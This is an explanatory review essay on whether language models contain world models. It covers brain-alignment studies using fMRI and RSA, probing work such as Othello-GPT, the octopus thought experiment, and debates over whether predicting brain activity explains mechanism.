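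Thirty people read each sentence four times in an fMRI scanner, and the researchers used RSA to compare the brain responses with several ways of representing the sentences. The invented example below shows why reusing words makes this a hard test. Each number is a sentence's similarity to the original sentence about the cameraman.

| Sentence | Averaged word vectors | Method that uses roles | Brain |
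|---|---|---|---|
| The cameraman brought the equipment to the director this morning | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| The cameraman brought the lunch to the director | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| The director brought the cameraman to the equipment | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Averaging gives the last sentence the same vector as the original, but in the brain recordings it is the least similar of the three. RSA here compares similarity rankings, and the rank correlation with the brain is −0.5 for averaged vectors and 1 for the method that uses roles.

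The next table gives the real correlations for the 918 pairs of sentences from the same group. The brain responses come from the language network. The last column compares each method with similarity ratings from 502 other people.

| Method | Correlation with brain | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged static word vectors | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers (average of five) | −0.045 | 0.639 |
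| Graphs of sentence meaning | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Static word vectors, separated by role | 0.070 | 0.698 |

Transformers did much better than averaged vectors but worse than the methods that explicitly represent who did what. Across all 5,778 pairs, most of which share few words, every method correlated positively with the brain recordings, and transformers and averaged vectors differed by only 0.001. A study using ordinary text could therefore miss the difference in how the methods handle structure.

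The best method compares the agents of two sentences, then the verbs, and so on. It relies on GPT-4 to identify these roles, so a transformer can clearly extract them. When the researchers asked GPT-4 directly how similar two sentences were, its answers correlated with the human ratings at 0.838, higher than the correlation for any method in the table. Fodor and colleagues accept that transformers contain information about roles, but argue that this information has too little influence on the overall similarity between sentences.

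*Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) supports this interpretation without brain data. It compared sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author" with a passive version ("The author was saved by the lawyer") and an active version with the roles swapped ("The author saved the lawyer"). In BERT, GPT-2 Small, Llama-2-7B and Persimmon-8B, similarity between activations reflected grammatical form but not whether the roles were the same, whereas people's ratings did depend on the roles. Some attention heads still identified the roles reliably, whatever the grammatical form.

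### What the reviewers questioned

An eLife reviewer of the first version of *When word order matters* pointed out that a low RSA correlation does not show that transformers lack syntactic information. Unlike a regression, RSA cannot filter out irrelevant differences, so information about topic or style can hide information about roles. The study therefore tests whether transformers and brains organise sentences alike overall, which is stricter than testing whether transformers carry the relevant information.

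Another concern was that the methods measure similarity in different ways. Two ways of comparing the same sentence graphs produced very different correlations with the brain, so part of a method's advantage could come from how it measures similarity. The reviewers also noted that many pairs differ in more than one respect, and that the graphs correlated most strongly with visual cortex, which may respond to how a sentence looks on the screen.

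Human similarity ratings barely correlated with brain responses for these pairs, even though the ratings were reliable, with a correlation of about 0.95 between two halves of the raters after a standard correction. If people's judgements of meaning do not match the brain patterns, a transformer's poor match with those patterns is weak evidence that it misrepresents meaning. Fodor and colleagues suggest that the ratings and brain responses did not match because the tasks differed too much. The raters compared two similar sentences side by side, while the people in the scanner read one at a time.

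The May 2026 revision answers some of these points. It includes models that represent only grammatical form, which correlated poorly with the brain. Controlling for responses in early visual cortex did not change the order of the four main methods. The editors call the evidence "solid" but note that the sentences are highly controlled and that some analyses could be more thorough. Four of the five transformers were specialised sentence encoders or similar models, not large chatbots, although most layers of Llama 3 also had negative correlations.

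A system has to represent who did what to whom before it can model an event, but that isn't enough. For example, someone can read "The lawyer saved the author" and work out who saved whom without inferring that the author had been in danger.

### Language and thought in the brain

People may make that inference outside the language network. Denning and colleagues summarise evidence that the brain's systems for analysing sentences are separate from those for common sense, logical reasoning and perception. Working out who saved whom engages the language network, while judging whether the rescue was plausible draws on other systems.

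In 2025, Casto and colleagues proposed that full understanding requires the language network to pass information to these other systems, which build a representation of the situation. For "The lawyer pulled the author out of the river", the language network would identify who pulled whom. Other areas might then represent the riverbank, the author's wet clothes and the lawyer's reasons for jumping in.

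If this is right, the brain builds its model of the situation outside the language network, so a high brain score in that network is little evidence about world models. A language model could match the language network perfectly and still not represent the fact that the author is wet. A match with brain areas outside the network would be more informative.

Lepori and colleagues found one such match by examining voxels that respond reliably to sentences but do not follow the two main patterns in the data, processing difficulty and abstractness. A cluster of 32 voxels responded to content about people, including relationships, emotions and actions. They then searched 1,490 other voxels for ones with the same preferences. Three of the eight participants had too few matching voxels to analyse. In the other five, 80% of the matching voxels lay near the junction of the left temporal and parietal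 lobes, in a region that other studies link to thinking about people's beliefs. Of the voxels that the same features predicted well but that had different preferences, 23% lay there.

Most of the matching voxels were outside the language network, but the researchers did not test whether these participants used the region to reason about beliefs. The features also detect mentions of people and feelings, and a model can detect these without representing what anyone believes.

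### Grammar or knowledge

If the match came from knowledge of the world, it should improve as a language model learns more facts and gets better at reasoning. AlKhamissi and colleagues tested this in 2025 by examining models at 34 stages of training on 300 billion tokens. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), the match with the brain peaked after 2 to 8 billion tokens, less than 3% of the way through training, then levelled off or declined. It developed alongside the models' command of grammar and other rules of language, not their ability to use language for tasks such as reasoning.

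The early peak in the match fits the division between language and thought. A model first learns what the brain's language network does, then learns things that people use other brain systems for. Such an early peak is also hard to reconcile with the idea that detailed world knowledge drives the match, though a model may already know a good deal about common objects and events after a few billion tokens.

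Aw and colleagues, by contrast, reported that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, improved the match with the language network in three fMRI datasets, and they linked the match to world knowledge. But Gao and colleagues found that two instruction-tuned versions of Llama predicted fMRI responses to reading no better than the original models, according to Sourati, Wu and colleagues (*Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, 2026). Ryskina, Tuckute and colleagues also found that instruction tuning had no noticeable effect in Qwen2.5 models (*Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities*, 2025).

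A correlation between knowledge and brain scores would also be hard to interpret, because models that know more are often larger and better at predicting words. A more informative experiment would vary how much a model knows about a topic while keeping its size and language ability the same, then test it on text about that topic.

### Concepts in words and pictures

Ryskina and colleagues looked for brain areas that represent concepts regardless of how people encounter them. Seventeen people had considered 180 concepts, such as "bird" and "art", in three formats: a sentence, a cloud of related words and a picture. For each voxel, the researchers listed the average response to every concept in each format. They then correlated the lists for each pair of formats and averaged the three correlations to get the voxel's score. A voxel scores high if, for example, it responds strongly to birds and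 weakly to art in all three formats.

Language models predicted responses better in areas with more such voxels. Across 360 brain areas, the correlation was 0.79 for sentences and 0.74 for word clouds. The relationship also held in a region on the underside of the brain that is involved in vision and responds little to language. There, voxels with more consistent responses had higher scores (*r* = 0.33), but voxels that responded more to language did not (*r* = 0.01).

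The match therefore extends beyond the language network, which is evidence that the models' activations carry information about concepts as well as linguistic form. However, the concept's name appeared in all three formats, even next to the pictures, so some voxels may have been consistent because people read the same word each time. Using unlabelled pictures would avoid this problem. Even then, a match would be evidence that the models represent what a bird is, not that they keep track of a particular bird in a story.

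### Captions that predict visual cortex

In *High-level visual representations in the human brain*, Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues (2025) used fMRI recordings made while eight people each looked at 9,000 to 10,000 unlabeled photographs of everyday scenes. Other people had written captions for the photographs. The researchers passed these captions through MPNet, a transformer that produces one vector per sentence, and used the vectors to predict the brain responses.

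The encoding model successfully predicted activity across much of the higher visual cortex and reproduced known specialisations. For new sentences about people, it predicted more activity in areas that respond to faces and bodies, and for sentences about landscapes, more activity in areas that respond to places. The researchers also predicted a caption vector from a person's brain activity and looked up the closest of 3.1 million captions, which often described the photograph well.

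A match for photographs is better evidence of shared knowledge about the world than a match for sentences, because the people in the scanner saw no text and a regression could not exploit word rate or word length. Using RSA, Doerig and colleagues found that vectors for full captions matched brain responses better than lists of the objects in the photograph did. The full-caption vectors also did better than the average of separate vectors for the caption's words, so the way MPNet combines the words matters.

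Word order mattered much less. When the researchers scrambled the captions, the new vectors had a correlation of 0.91 with the originals and matched the brain about as well. This suggests that MPNet captures which things and actions belong together in a scene, and that the match does not depend on sentence structure. Knowing what belongs together is usually enough to understand "a person walking a dog on the grass", because the roles are rarely reversed. Including photographs of unusual scenes in which word order changes the meaning, such as a dog pushing a person in a pram, would make the test stronger.

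MPNet was also trained to give similar vectors to different captions of the same photograph, using captions from the collection that supplied the photographs in this study. It received only text, but the pairs gave it information that an ordinary language model lacks about which descriptions fit the same scene. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) used caption vectors from two newer text models, Qwen3 Embedding and KaLM Embedding, and again found a match in brain areas selective for places, faces and bodies.

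The captions leave out part of what the brain represents. Doerig and colleagues trained image-recognition networks to predict a caption's vector from its photograph. The networks' activations matched the brain better than the caption vectors did, probably because they retained visual details missing from the captions. The caption vectors therefore resemble a summary of what is in a scene. Each photograph shows a single moment, so the experiment does not test whether a language model can represent what happens next.

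### Experts in numbers, places and people

Sourati and colleagues tested whether a language model matches a specialised brain system better when the model concentrates on the same kind of content. They created six versions of each of three models (LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4-14B), specialised in sensory, spatial, numerical, social or abstract content, or in reasoning. They made one set of these versions with prompts and another with further training on relevant text. They located the corresponding brain regions mostly with a database that records which areas published studies report alongside terms for each domain.

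For each region, the researchers ranked the six experts by how much better each predicted responses inside the region than outside it. If the choice of expert made no difference, the matching expert's average rank would be 3.5. The researchers subtracted the actual average from 3.5 to get a score. For example, if the matching experts ranked 1, 2, 2, 3, 1 and 3 in their own regions, the average would be 2 and the score 1.5.

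The score was positive in all 18 combinations of model, method and dataset, and significant in 12. The highest score was 1.56, for LLaMA with prompts and fMRI recordings of three people. Control versions with irrelevant specialities, such as zebra stripes or pirate English, did not generally produce the same pattern. A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so the relevant information must already be in the model.

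The effect is consistent but very small. On average, the matching expert's correlation with brain responses was less than 0.007 higher than the other experts' in every combination, and often less than 0.001 higher. Specialisation also barely changed LLaMA's average score across the whole brain in the largest dataset.

The result suggests that models trained on text separate kinds of content in some of the same ways as the brain, including in regions outside the language network. That separation could still come from vocabulary, although experts created with instructions did better than versions given only a list of words from the domain in seven of nine comparisons. For Qwen3, the word lists worked as well or better in both datasets of people listening to stories. A social expert might also make every passage about people stand out without representing what each character knows.

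### Models trained to lose the match

The studies above compare activations with brain recordings, but Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, changed the language models and examined the consequences. They added a layer to each model and trained it to predict fMRI responses to a text from the model's activations. At the same time, they trained the rest of the model to make those predictions fail while still predicting words in the text. This should remove information that predicts brain responses without making the model worse at predicting words.

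The control models went through the same training, but with the fMRI images in random order, so the training did not push them to lose that information. The researchers used BERT, GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B, with recordings of people reading *Harry Potter* or autobiographical stories. They then trained probes to do more than 200 language tasks using each model's activations.

The models that had lost their match to the brain did worse overall than the controls. The difference was significant for BERT and Llama but narrowly missed significance for GPT-2 with *Harry Potter* (*p* = 0.055). With the other stories, GPT-2's results were inconsistent because the training had removed less of the match. When the researchers averaged the results by type of task, no single type (syntax, meaning, discourse, reasoning or word forms) showed a significant difference. Models trained to match the brain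 better beat the controls in every setting, but in some settings they did worse than the original models, which had none of this training.

Merlin and Toneva conclude that the match is important for language ability. A simpler explanation is that information about word meaning and grammatical category helps both to predict brain responses and to do language tasks with a probe. Removing that information would harm both, whether or not the resemblance to the brain matters in itself. The control does not rule this out, because using random fMRI images does not train a model to lose any particular information about the text.

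The tasks also use probes, so they mainly measure what information can be decoded. To learn about world models, researchers could give the altered models the boxes test or stories with moving objects. If the models lost track of the objects but still handled grammar, the information that predicts brain responses would include something about the situation described.

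## Do these findings show a world model or only statistical prediction?

Researchers who know these experiments well still draw opposite conclusions from them. Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* cites a 2022 survey that asked language-processing researchers whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language "in some non-trivial sense", and they split almost evenly. Models have improved greatly since then, but the disagreement has lasted, partly because the sceptics have different doubts.

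### What the sceptics doubt

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system cannot learn meaning from text alone. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate, which is usually about something outside language.

Their best-known argument is a thought experiment. Two people live on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict one person's replies by finding patterns in the messages. It then cuts the cable and takes that person's place. It manages small talk, but when the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to use some sticks as a defence, it cannot help because it knows nothing about bears or sticks. It also could not pick out a coconut, even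 if the two people had often discussed coconuts.

The octopus story combines a prediction about behaviour with a claim about reference. The prediction has held up poorly, since chatbots readily give sensible advice about bears. That may be because they have read a great deal about bears, while the octopus saw only two people's messages. But if enough text makes up for never having met a bear, the example no longer shows a limit on what text can teach. The claim about reference could still be true, because a chatbot could give good advice even if nothing linked its word "bear" to an actual animal. That claim applies only to systems that learn from text alone, and many current models also learn from images.

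The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning predicted more broadly that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence". Subbarao Kambhampati, another sceptic, attributes the models' success to approximate retrieval from a vast store of memorised text.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in 2025 that language models lack stable representations that they can update. A conventional chess program stores the board and changes it after every move. Marcus points out that chatbots can state the rules of chess and still make illegal moves, which suggests that they store no such board. A model could still contain a great deal of information about the world without storing and updating a representation of it in this way. By Marcus's standard, CodeLlama-13B has no world model of the boxes, since it seems to gather the relevant sentences only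 when it reaches the question. Othello-GPT comes closer, but it also works out each new board from the list of moves instead of updating a stored one.

Mitchell's doubts are about the form of the representation. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell recalls trying and failing, with collaborators, to disprove the finding that linear probes can read Othello-GPT's board. But Mitchell expects a world model to be abstract and easy to use for new questions, and a large collection of local rules is neither. Researchers have found similar collections in networks that do arithmetic or plan routes.

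Mitchell also suggests that people need compact models because they have little working memory, think slowly and must save energy, while a network with billions of parameters may not need them because it can store an enormous number of special rules. In early 2025, Mitchell concluded that strong evidence for abstract world models in language models was still lacking.

### Why prediction might require a model of causes

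Defenders of the world-model interpretation rely on two arguments. One, based on experiments, is that if a probe can read a state that the text never mentions, and changing that state changes the output as expected, then the network represents the state and uses it. The first Othello paper impressed researchers such as Chris Olah and Andrew Ng, and the later edits with linear probes strengthened the argument.

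The other, more general argument comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. He calls text "a projection of the world" and argues that a network trained to predict it learns a compressed representation of the people and things behind it. Prediction is closely related to compression because, with a suitable code, a token to which the model gives probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits to store. Training lowers the average of this quantity, so the text takes less space to store as the model's predictions improve.

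A harbour log might record the time of one high tide each day to the minute. A day has 1,440 minutes, so encoding each time without any knowledge of tides takes log₂ 1,440, or about 10.5 bits. The tide comes about 50 minutes later each day. If a model uses this pattern to narrow the time to, say, a 64-minute window, encoding it takes 6 bits. If the Moon's phase narrows the window to, say, eight minutes, it takes 3 bits. The Moon's phase also helps predict other details in the log, such as how high the water rose and whether the night watch needed lamps. Representing the Moon would therefore help a model compress the whole log, even if the log never mentions it.

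There are two gaps in this argument. Proper compression counts the size of the model as well:

total length = bits for the model + bits for the text, given the model

Ordinary training minimises mainly the second term. A very large network can therefore store separate corrections for each harbour with little penalty, which is what Mitchell suspects. The other gap is that a network can represent a useful hidden variable without representing the laws that govern it. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor combined oscillations whose periods match the motions of the Sun and Moon, but no part of it represented gravity. The transformer trained on orbits likewise predicted planets' positions almost perfectly but did not apply Newton's law to new tasks.

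### Grades between a map and a simulator

Jacob Andreas's scale runs from lookup tables through maps and orreries to simulators. It classifies models by which questions they can answer and how much work the answers take, so a yes-or-no verdict isn't needed. Mitchell likens word embeddings that place cities or dates in order to maps, and the ability to follow who does what in a story to an orrery. Mitchell knew of little evidence for detailed causal simulators in language models. Qwen2.5-7B later came closer after researchers trained it to predict the effect of each action in a simulated household, but that training targeted this skill specifically.

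An internal map is useful only if something can read it, and Mitchell notes that we poorly understand what does this in a brain or a network. In a language model, the later layers must read the map, so a model can have a map without being able to use it. For example, GPT-2 represents the months in a circle but usually fails to name the month that comes four months after March.

In their two-part survey *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner criticise the "redescription fallacy", the common mistake of denying that a system has some ability because its workings can also be described in simpler terms, such as "just predicting the next token". A brain can be described as cells exchanging ions and chemicals, yet it can still represent a riverbank. Describing a language model as a next-token predictor therefore doesn't rule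 out a world model, but the claim that it has one still needs evidence. Millière and Buckner look for answers in experiments that intervene on a model's internal states.

### Why "statistical" and "world model" do not exclude each other

A commenter on Mitchell's essay wondered how finding a representation of the Othello board inside the network could count against the view that the network learned only statistics. The moves determine the board, so the relation between them is itself a statistical regularity.

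The puzzle disappears once we separate what a network computes from how it computes it. Let *h* be the text so far, *x* the next token and *s* a possible state of the situation, such as a position on the board. If the next token depends on the history only through the state, then

*P*(*x* | *h*) = Σₛ *P*(*x* | *s*) *P*(*s* | *h*)

The left side is a statistic of the text, and the right side is a way to compute the same number with a world model, by working out which states are likely and what each would lead to.

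Suppose a text contains 20 reports, each saying either that someone pressed a light switch or that nobody did. The light is off at first, and each press changes it. The text then ends with "The light is on" or "The light is off". A table that lists the right ending for every sequence of reports needs 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 entries, while a system that keeps track of the light only has to store whether it is on. Both make identical predictions for these texts, so both have learned the statistics perfectly. But if a text has 21 reports, the tracking system can still predict the ending, while the table has no entry for it. A researcher could also change the tracking system's prediction by switching its representation of the light, which the table doesn't have.

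Much of the dispute therefore depends on how broadly people use "statistical". *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code* (Nastase, Zada and colleagues, 2026) uses it for every dependency in language, including agreement between a verb and a distant subject, and the use of a whole conversation to determine whether "cold" describes the weather, a personality or an illness. In this sense, tracking the light is statistical too, and calling a model "only statistical" rules nothing out. In a narrower sense, "statistical" covers only which words tend to occur near each other. The claim is then testable, and it accounts for much of the evidence from places and dates but fails for Othello-GPT.

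Text reflects the world, so even narrow statistics of text can recover some of the world's structure, such as the circular order of the months. Text also reflects the habits of writers, which is why the curve that represents historical years has kinks at the world wars. A perfect model of text would have to represent both the world and those habits.

Text also leaves some facts open. In a mirror image of our world, people would use the word "left" for what we would call the right, and every book would read exactly like its counterpart here. A model could not learn from any amount of text which of the two worlds it describes. Most words are less symmetrical than "left" and "right", so text leaves less ambiguity about what they refer to.

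### What remains in dispute

Bender and Koller's octopus thought experiment most directly raises the question of reference, and recent work bears on this question. Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on large and varied data converge on the same representations. *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (Mineault, 2026) cites a demonstration that the representations of text models and image models can be aligned without any matched text-image pairs.

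An invented example shows how this is possible. In a text model, "coconut" is 1 unit from "palm tree" and 3 from "bear", and "palm tree" is 2 from "bear". An image model sorts photographs into three unlabelled groups, P, Q and R. P and Q are 2 units apart, Q and R are 1 apart, and P and R are 3 apart. The two sets of distances match only if P is the bears, Q the palm trees and R the coconuts. An octopus that could later see the islands might therefore find the coconuts without anyone pointing to one.

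This weakens the claim that text contains nothing that could connect words to things. But it does not show that a text-only model refers to coconuts, because the matching requires a second system that has seen them. Mineault also notes follow-up work arguing that such convergence does not always hold.

The other disputes are about use, coherence and generalisation. Here, and for reference, it is possible to say what would count against each side.

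| Question | A finding against the sceptics | A finding against the defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model use the state? | Changing a decoded state changes many different answers in the right way | The state stays decodable, but removing every trace of it changes nothing |
| Is the state coherent? | Different descriptions of one situation lead to the same predictions, even after surprises | Contradictions remain however much the model trains |
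| Does it generalise? | A model that learned Othello on an 8 × 8 board adapts to a 10 × 10 board after a few games | Accuracy falls to chance once the usual word associations no longer help |
| Does it refer? | The structure of text alone is enough to match words to images reliably | The matching works only with labelled pairs |

The evidence rules out the extreme answers on both sides. Memorised sequences cannot explain Othello-GPT's success at predicting legal moves, and the taxi models predict routes well without a coherent model of the streets.

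A finding can count against a side only if the method could have given the opposite result. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found voxels that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had tested many voxels without correcting for the number of tests. If noise passes the threshold once in a thousand tests, about 90 out of 90,000 voxels would pass by chance.

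Méloux and colleagues argue that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, report its uncertainty and test it against a specific alternative account of what the network computes. For example, researchers who claim that a model contains a map of the world would need to show that the map predicts better than an alternative, such as a set of directions in the model's activations that represent countries and regions, and not just better than nothing.

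### A population code in models and brains

The brain evidence has led to a similar debate, and Nastase and colleagues take the more ambitious position. They start from the idea of a population code, in which the brain represents something as a pattern of activity across many neurons, each of which responds to many different things. Language models also represent words as patterns across many units. The researchers argue that, in both brains and models, one such code can represent sounds, grammar and meaning together, without a separate system of symbols for each.

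Their other principle is that both systems learn from examples in context instead of applying rules. English speakers say "he drove her crazy" but not "he drove her sad", although "he made her sad" is fine. A language model learns which adjectives follow each verb, whereas a linguist might look for a rule that separates the two verbs. The model learns regular and irregular past tenses in the same way.

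This challenges a long tradition of comparing language to algebra. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John", as if the names filled slots in a formula. Nastase and colleagues reply that it matters what fills the slots, since "Tyler loves pancakes" makes sense and "Pancakes love Tyler" does not. They add that rule-based programs never handled everyday language well, while language models now match or exceed people at many language tasks. They conclude that these models are a simpler and more biologically relevant account of human language than the alternatives.

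In *No country for old linguists*, Murphy (2026) agrees that the cortex should not be divided neatly into regions that each have their own linguistic job, and that a match between brain activity and a language model can narrow down hypotheses about mechanisms. But Murphy objects that a match does not identify a mechanism. Murphy notes that Nastase and colleagues accept that an encoding model can capture features of brain activity without showing a shared architecture or algorithm. Yet they later write of "shared computational principles", and finally of a "fully mechanistic model" of language.

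### Where the inference has a gap

Written out in full, the inference from brain scores to a shared mechanism has six steps:

1. An encoding model predicts brain responses to new text from a language model's activations.
2. The activations and the brain responses therefore vary with some of the same properties of the text.
3. These properties include meaning and grammar, not only position or word rate.
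4. The brain and the model represent the properties in a similar format.
5. They compute those representations in the same way.
6. The language model is therefore a mechanistic model of human language.

If a language model's activations successfully predict brain recordings, the model and the brain share some properties, provided the test data are properly separate. Identifying those properties takes much more work because, as Paris and Finn point out, a single layer mixes thousands of features and any combination of them may support the prediction. Showing that the model and the brain represent information in a similar format is harder still, since a linear map can ignore most of the activations. A similar format is also a weak form of similarity, because almost every neural network spreads information across many units, including networks that have never processed language.

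The largest gap is between showing that two systems use a similar format and showing that they perform the same computation. Suppose two programs report how many lemons a shop has. One keeps a running total, and the other keeps every receipt and adds them all up for each report. After a delivery of 10 lemons, a sale of 3 and a delivery of 5, both will have reported totals of 10, 7 and 12. An encoding model fitted to one program's reports would predict the other's perfectly, even though the programs compute them differently.

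Other experiments would distinguish the programs. If someone destroys the first receipt, the program that keeps a running total still reports 12, but the program that adds up receipts reports 2. The second program also takes longer to answer as receipts accumulate. Zhang and colleagues call for causal and temporal tests like these.

*Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path as the human brain* (2025) compared 17 language models with the brain signals of people who listened to ten hours of an audiobook. The models' early layers tended to match early brain responses best, and deeper layers tended to match later ones. This order appeared in both transformers, which look back at earlier words, and recurrent networks, which update a single summary as they read. It therefore can't be used to tell which kind of network the brain resembles.

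Nastase and colleagues could defend the weaker conclusion that brains and language models share some principles but not a mechanism. Birds and aeroplanes, for example, both fly by generating lift, although only birds flap their wings. Brains and language models might both learn from context and use population codes but have little else in common. That would be an interesting discovery, but it would not make a language model a fully mechanistic account of human language.

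### When the best decoder is the wrong mechanism

Murphy (2026), in *Formal Properties of Language as Constraints on Neural Dynamics*, proposes to judge theories first by whether they preserve the structure of language, and then by how well they predict brain activity. For example, "old men and women" can mean that only the men are old or that both the men and the women are, so a mechanism must distinguish two ways of grouping the same words. Murphy also requires the operation that joins two elements to be commutative, so that joining A to B gives the same result as joining B to A. In theories of this type, grammar groups words before ordering them.

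Here is a simplified illustration with one number per word: 1 for "old", 2 for "men" and 4 for "women".

| Rule for joining two elements | "Old" applies to the men only | "Old" applies to both | Does the order matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First + 2 × second | 13 | 21 | yes |
| Average of the two | 2.75 | 2 | no |

A decoder could tell the readings apart under either rule. If both signals contained equal noise, it would be far more accurate under the first rule, where the results differ by 8, than under the second, where they differ by 0.75. But the first rule violates the requirement that order should not matter. Similarly, in Murphy's simulations, the rules that allowed the most accurate decoding were among those already excluded.

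Nastase and colleagues reject the kind of grammatical theory that supplies this requirement, so they need not accept the conclusion about any particular rule. The example still shows that the signal that is easiest to read may not come from the right mechanism. Testing cases where the theories disagree could help decide which requirements the brain obeys. Zhang and colleagues suggest that rule-based grammar would gain support if the hierarchical structure of sentences explained brain responses beyond what word predictability and similarity of meaning explain. Statistical accounts would gain support if disrupting a particular computation in a language model predicted the errors people make when the matching brain process is disrupted.

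A poor match does not identify a mechanism either. GPT-4 could identify the roles in the study's reordered sentences, although news coverage such as *Human brains track who did what to whom in ways AI language models don't* (Dolan, 2026) presents the study as evidence that brains and models organise meaning differently.

### Prediction and explanation in neuroscience

The same question divides neuroscientists who build models directly from brain data. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that several teams are spending tens of millions of dollars in the hope that these models will keep improving with more recordings, as language models did with more text. Meta, Stanford University and Neuralink all released or began building one in 2026. In *The Journal of Neuroscience* that November, Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated whether models that successfully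 predict brain activity will also help explain it. They also discussed whether an explanation would have to include the body.

Older theories often both predicted and explained. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding* gives the example of Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, whose four-variable equations for the nerve impulse predicted its shape and explained it by sodium flowing quickly into the cell and potassium flowing slowly out. AlphaFold, by contrast, predicts the shapes of proteins very accurately but gives no explanation a person could reason with. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work and what they might and might not teach us about the brain* asks whether anyone will find a short description of the new brain models, comparable to the laws that explain why someone on a swivel chair spins faster when they pull in their arms.

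In the debate, Mineault proposes studying where networks and brains differ. If capable networks converge by default, agreement with the brain is unsurprising, and researchers can learn more about how the brain works from the differences. The evidence comes from vision, where networks explain only about half the variance in the responses of neurons in a high-level visual area of the cortex, a figure that has barely improved in ten years. Among networks that classify more than about 70% of images correctly, the more accurate ones explain these responses less well. More training data continues to make networks behave more like people, but their match with neurons levels off.

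Muzellec and Kar also reversed the usual encoding model and predicted a network's activations from brain responses. This was harder than predicting brain responses from the network, which suggests that the network has features with no counterpart in the recorded neurons. An ordinary encoding model would not reveal such features. Language researchers could run the same test on their existing recordings, although fMRI is so coarse that a feature missing from the scan might still be present in the brain.
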